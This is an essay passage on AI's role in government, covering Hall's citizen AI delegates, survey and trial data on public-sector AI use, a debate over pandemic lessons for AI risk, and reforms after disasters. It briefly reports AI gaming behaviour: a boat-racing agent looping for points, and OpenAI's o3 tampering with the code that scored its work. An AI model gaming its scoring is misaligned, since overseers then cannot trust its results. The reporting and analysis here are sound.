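Andrew Hall, the political economist who helped reassess the shark-attack result, starts with citizens instead of leaders. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he compares AI with the printing press, which made information easier to get and helped bring about modern democracy after roughly two centuries of upheaval. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see their situation clearly and act on it. He doesn't expect these tools to settle conflicts over values.

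The first part of his plan is better information. Hall cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that heavier newspaper coverage of US politicians produced better-informed voters and harder-working legislators. AI could do more, but it still makes naive mistakes. Hall's group found that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's own website but very little from established newspapers.

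Next, every citizen would have an AI delegate to follow council meetings, claim benefits, file comments on proposed rules and track what representatives do. Hall's own experiments show that such delegates are still unreliable. After repetitive work, agents drifted from their initial political views. Small wording changes to a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's voting advice. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done.

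The companies that build the models also control the delegates, so a citizen might not be able to rely on a delegate to file a complaint against its maker. Hall therefore wants binding limits on the companies. He thinks they will accept such limits only under pressure from governments, competitors or the public, and that none of these pressures is strong enough yet. He notes that the threat of regulation works only if the government can credibly carry it out, so his plan for making government more competent depends partly on the government already being competent.

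| | Shulman | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Leaders trust systems that their allies have built or audited | Citizens come to trust AI as researchers reduce its bias and improve its sources |
| Access | Top leaders have advisers first, and can extend them to officials below | Everyone has a delegate that answers to its user instead of the company |
| Will to act | Good policy also helps leaders stay in power | Better-informed citizens put pressure on politicians, and companies accept limits on their power |

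### How much governments use AI

Public sector workers have taken up AI faster than their organizations have. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI, compared with 22% in a 2023 survey. In seven European Union countries, 65% had used it, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Workers used it mostly for emails, documents and reports, and least for dealing directly with the public. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's guidance on generative AI, which was then just over a year old.

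The respondents came from an online platform for paid surveys, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most officials. Gallup found much lower use in the United States, where 43% of public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025 (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). Of the Americans Esnaashari and colleagues had surveyed nine months earlier, 74% had used it at work. The 74% includes people who had since stopped, but they can explain only part of the gap.

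Gallup also asked private employees the same questions:

| US employees, late 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organization has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

Public employees are more likely than private ones to have desk jobs, which suit AI, so the near tie in overall use overstates how well government has adopted it. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently. Firms have also kept adopting AI. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 52% of all US workers used AI in their jobs and 47% said their employer had adopted it. But in February 2026 Gallup found only limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how whole organizations work, so government may not be far behind in the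 kind of change that matters most.

Official inventories in the United States also show rapid growth from a low base. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 11 agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of all kinds of AI in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise because it uses a lower total for 2024. Nearly 60% of the uses whose status Brookings could determine were still pilots or had not started.

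Using more AI doesn't guarantee better government. US agencies must explain how they test and monitor AI that serves as the main basis for important decisions, yet more than 85% of such systems in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies also start preparing a budget about 18 months before the year it covers, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

### What official trials have measured

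Britain has published the most useful trials, mainly of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. The largest involved about 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments, and the UK government reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure came from the users' own estimates, with no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) made a more careful estimate. It gave Copilot licences to 3,549 central office staff, then surveyed them and a group of similar staff without licences. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and all the results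 were self-reported. The trial also excluded job centre staff who deal with benefit claimants.

Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a 7.4-hour working day. Esnaashari and colleagues note that productivity in British public services grew by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, so a 4% gain would match about two decades of that growth. Technical staff may save more. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports on a trial of AI coding assistants with more than 1,000 specialists.

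Saving staff time improves government only if staff use that time well. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a three-month trial at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) with 1,000 licences. The website Resultsense (2025) reports that the department's evaluators found no conclusive evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Many DWP users said they spent the time on more valuable work, such as planning and running projects, but DWP did not measure whether claimants got faster or more accurate decisions.

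Some newer uses of AI come closer to producing a public benefit. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*, from December 2026, reports on a trial across 18 British departments. If the departments fix those flaws, their systems will be safer, whether or not AI saves staff any time.

Agencies could improve faster by learning from one another's trials. *Productivity improvement*, a case study by Britain's National Audit Office, describes how the probation service introduced an AI transcription tool, so that other public bodies can copy the steps. In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI. But official learning can be slow. DBT (2026) published its evaluation of another AI tool, Redbox, 18 months after the trial ended, when much stronger models were available.

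### What the pandemic suggests about AI

The evidence on AI tools concerns routine work, while Krakovna worried about how institutions respond to an unfamiliar danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized her post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better but doubted that they would fail in the same way with AI.

Shah argued that the pandemic had posed many new problems. For instance, countries short of masks could not buy them from places without an epidemic, because there were none. He expected the underlying causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Krakovna answered that a shortage of protective equipment was easy to foresee, and another participant pointed out that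 governments had also failed at problems they understood well. Shah accepted that this undercut his first point.

Shah's second point was that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but, he thought, would be fast enough if AI took several years to become dangerous. In many countries in March 2020, cases doubled about every three days. At that rate, an unchecked outbreak grows about a million-fold in two months. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle instead doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of only 1.4 during a two-month delay, but by a factor of about 23 during an 18-month wait for a new law to take effect.

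Krakovna thought governments' response to the pandemic in 2020 was the better comparison for an AI takeoff lasting months. For a takeoff lasting years, the better comparison was their preparation before 2020, when they had years of warnings and did little. That record is much less reassuring than the two-month reaction in 2020.

Shah also pointed out that people can prevent dangerous AI systems from being deployed, but can't stop new viruses from arising. He thought institutions worked well enough that the chance of human extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if aligning it proved impossible. This is a modest defence of institutions, and it requires wide agreement. Another participant expected some AI companies to be as careful as New Zealand had been with the virus and others to be much less so. Unlike New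 Zealand's caution, which protected its own residents for a long time, one company's caution does not protect anybody from a careless rival.

They also disagreed about what it takes to learn from a problem. In 2016, OpenAI described an AI system it had trained on a boat-racing game, which scored more points by circling and hitting the same targets than it could by finishing the race. Shah noted that one could see this as a quirk of one game or as an early example of the general problem that AI systems don't always do what people want. If institutions learn only the narrow lesson, each new system will surprise them, much as the lessons of SARS left most of them unprepared for a virus that spread without symptoms.

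Later events partly support both of them. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work. This fits Shah's expectation that old problems would recur in stronger systems, but it also shows that a problem spotted early can remain unsolved. Britain began testing advanced models before any AI catastrophe, which fits his point about prevention. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, governments may not have the several years he counted on.

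Governments' record on pandemics has stayed uneven. They reacted faster to Omicron, but Krakovna noted in a later review that the possibility of a laboratory leak had led to no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest research of this kind.

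### When disasters lead to lasting reform

South Korea's government learned from an earlier coronavirus outbreak. In 2015, MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and many Koreans blamed a slow and secretive official response. The government then changed the rules so that health officials could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. In early February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first COVID-19 case, officials approved a commercial test, while American laboratories were still waiting for one that worked.

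A much older reform has lasted for more than 60 years. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved it, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers and required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, so a bill was ready when the public started paying attention. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the effectiveness requirement had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably more effective.

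Ontario, by contrast, let a reform lapse. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, the province stockpiled about 55 million protective masks. Its auditor reported that more than 80% of the province's emergency supplies had expired by 2017. Ontario had not replaced most of the masks when COVID-19 arrived.

Ontario's government had to keep paying for its reform, whereas the Korean and American governments changed rules that would stay in force until someone repealed them. A stockpile, like other reserve capacity, is easy to mistake for waste. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the Korean reform faced an easy test because the next epidemic came within five years and from a similar virus. But the cases suggest that governments should put the lessons of a crisis into law while people still remember it.

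### Reform under threat of replacement

Agencies may also reform because they fear being closed. After Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responded so slowly that members of Congress proposed abolishing it. James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, took over in 1993. He shifted staff and money away from Cold War preparations for nuclear attack and began sending supplies before storms arrived. Within a few years FEMA had a much better reputation. After 2001 the agency got new leaders and lost its independence and many experienced staff, and the improvement was gone by the time Hurricane Katrina struck.

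Florida's schools provide more systematic evidence. From 1999, the state graded its public schools, and pupils at a school that received two F grades within four years could leave for a private school at public expense. Cecilia Rouse, Jane Hannaway and colleagues found in *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (2013) that schools under this pressure changed how they taught and that their pupils' test scores rose. The embarrassment of an F may have mattered as much as the threat of losing pupils. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that some schools also gamed the system by reclassifying weak pupils as disabled, which kept their scores out of the grades.

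In such cases selection and adaptation are hard to separate. If every weak agency reforms in time, none closes, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the whole gain counts as adaptation, even though the threat of selection caused it. Counting closures can therefore understate how much selection matters, which supports the hopeful argument.

But the threat of closure encourages reform only if it depends on performance. Suppose an agency's leaders would accept up to three extra percentage points of yearly closure risk to avoid the trouble of a reform. If weak agencies face a 6% risk and competent ones 1%, reform is worthwhile. If every agency faces 6%, the leaders gain nothing by reforming and would do better to look for political allies. Leaders of British agencies had little reason to fear closure for missing their targets, and American agencies that changed their missions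 ahead of legislation seem to have faced a higher risk of closure.

Threats can also discourage staff from using tools that might help them. Brookings suggests that federal employees may have become more hesitant about AI because the Trump administration linked it to job cuts through DOGE. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has called public-sector use of AI "a matter of survival", according to Global Government Forum. He paired the warning with practical help, including a workshop where officials learn to build their own AI services.
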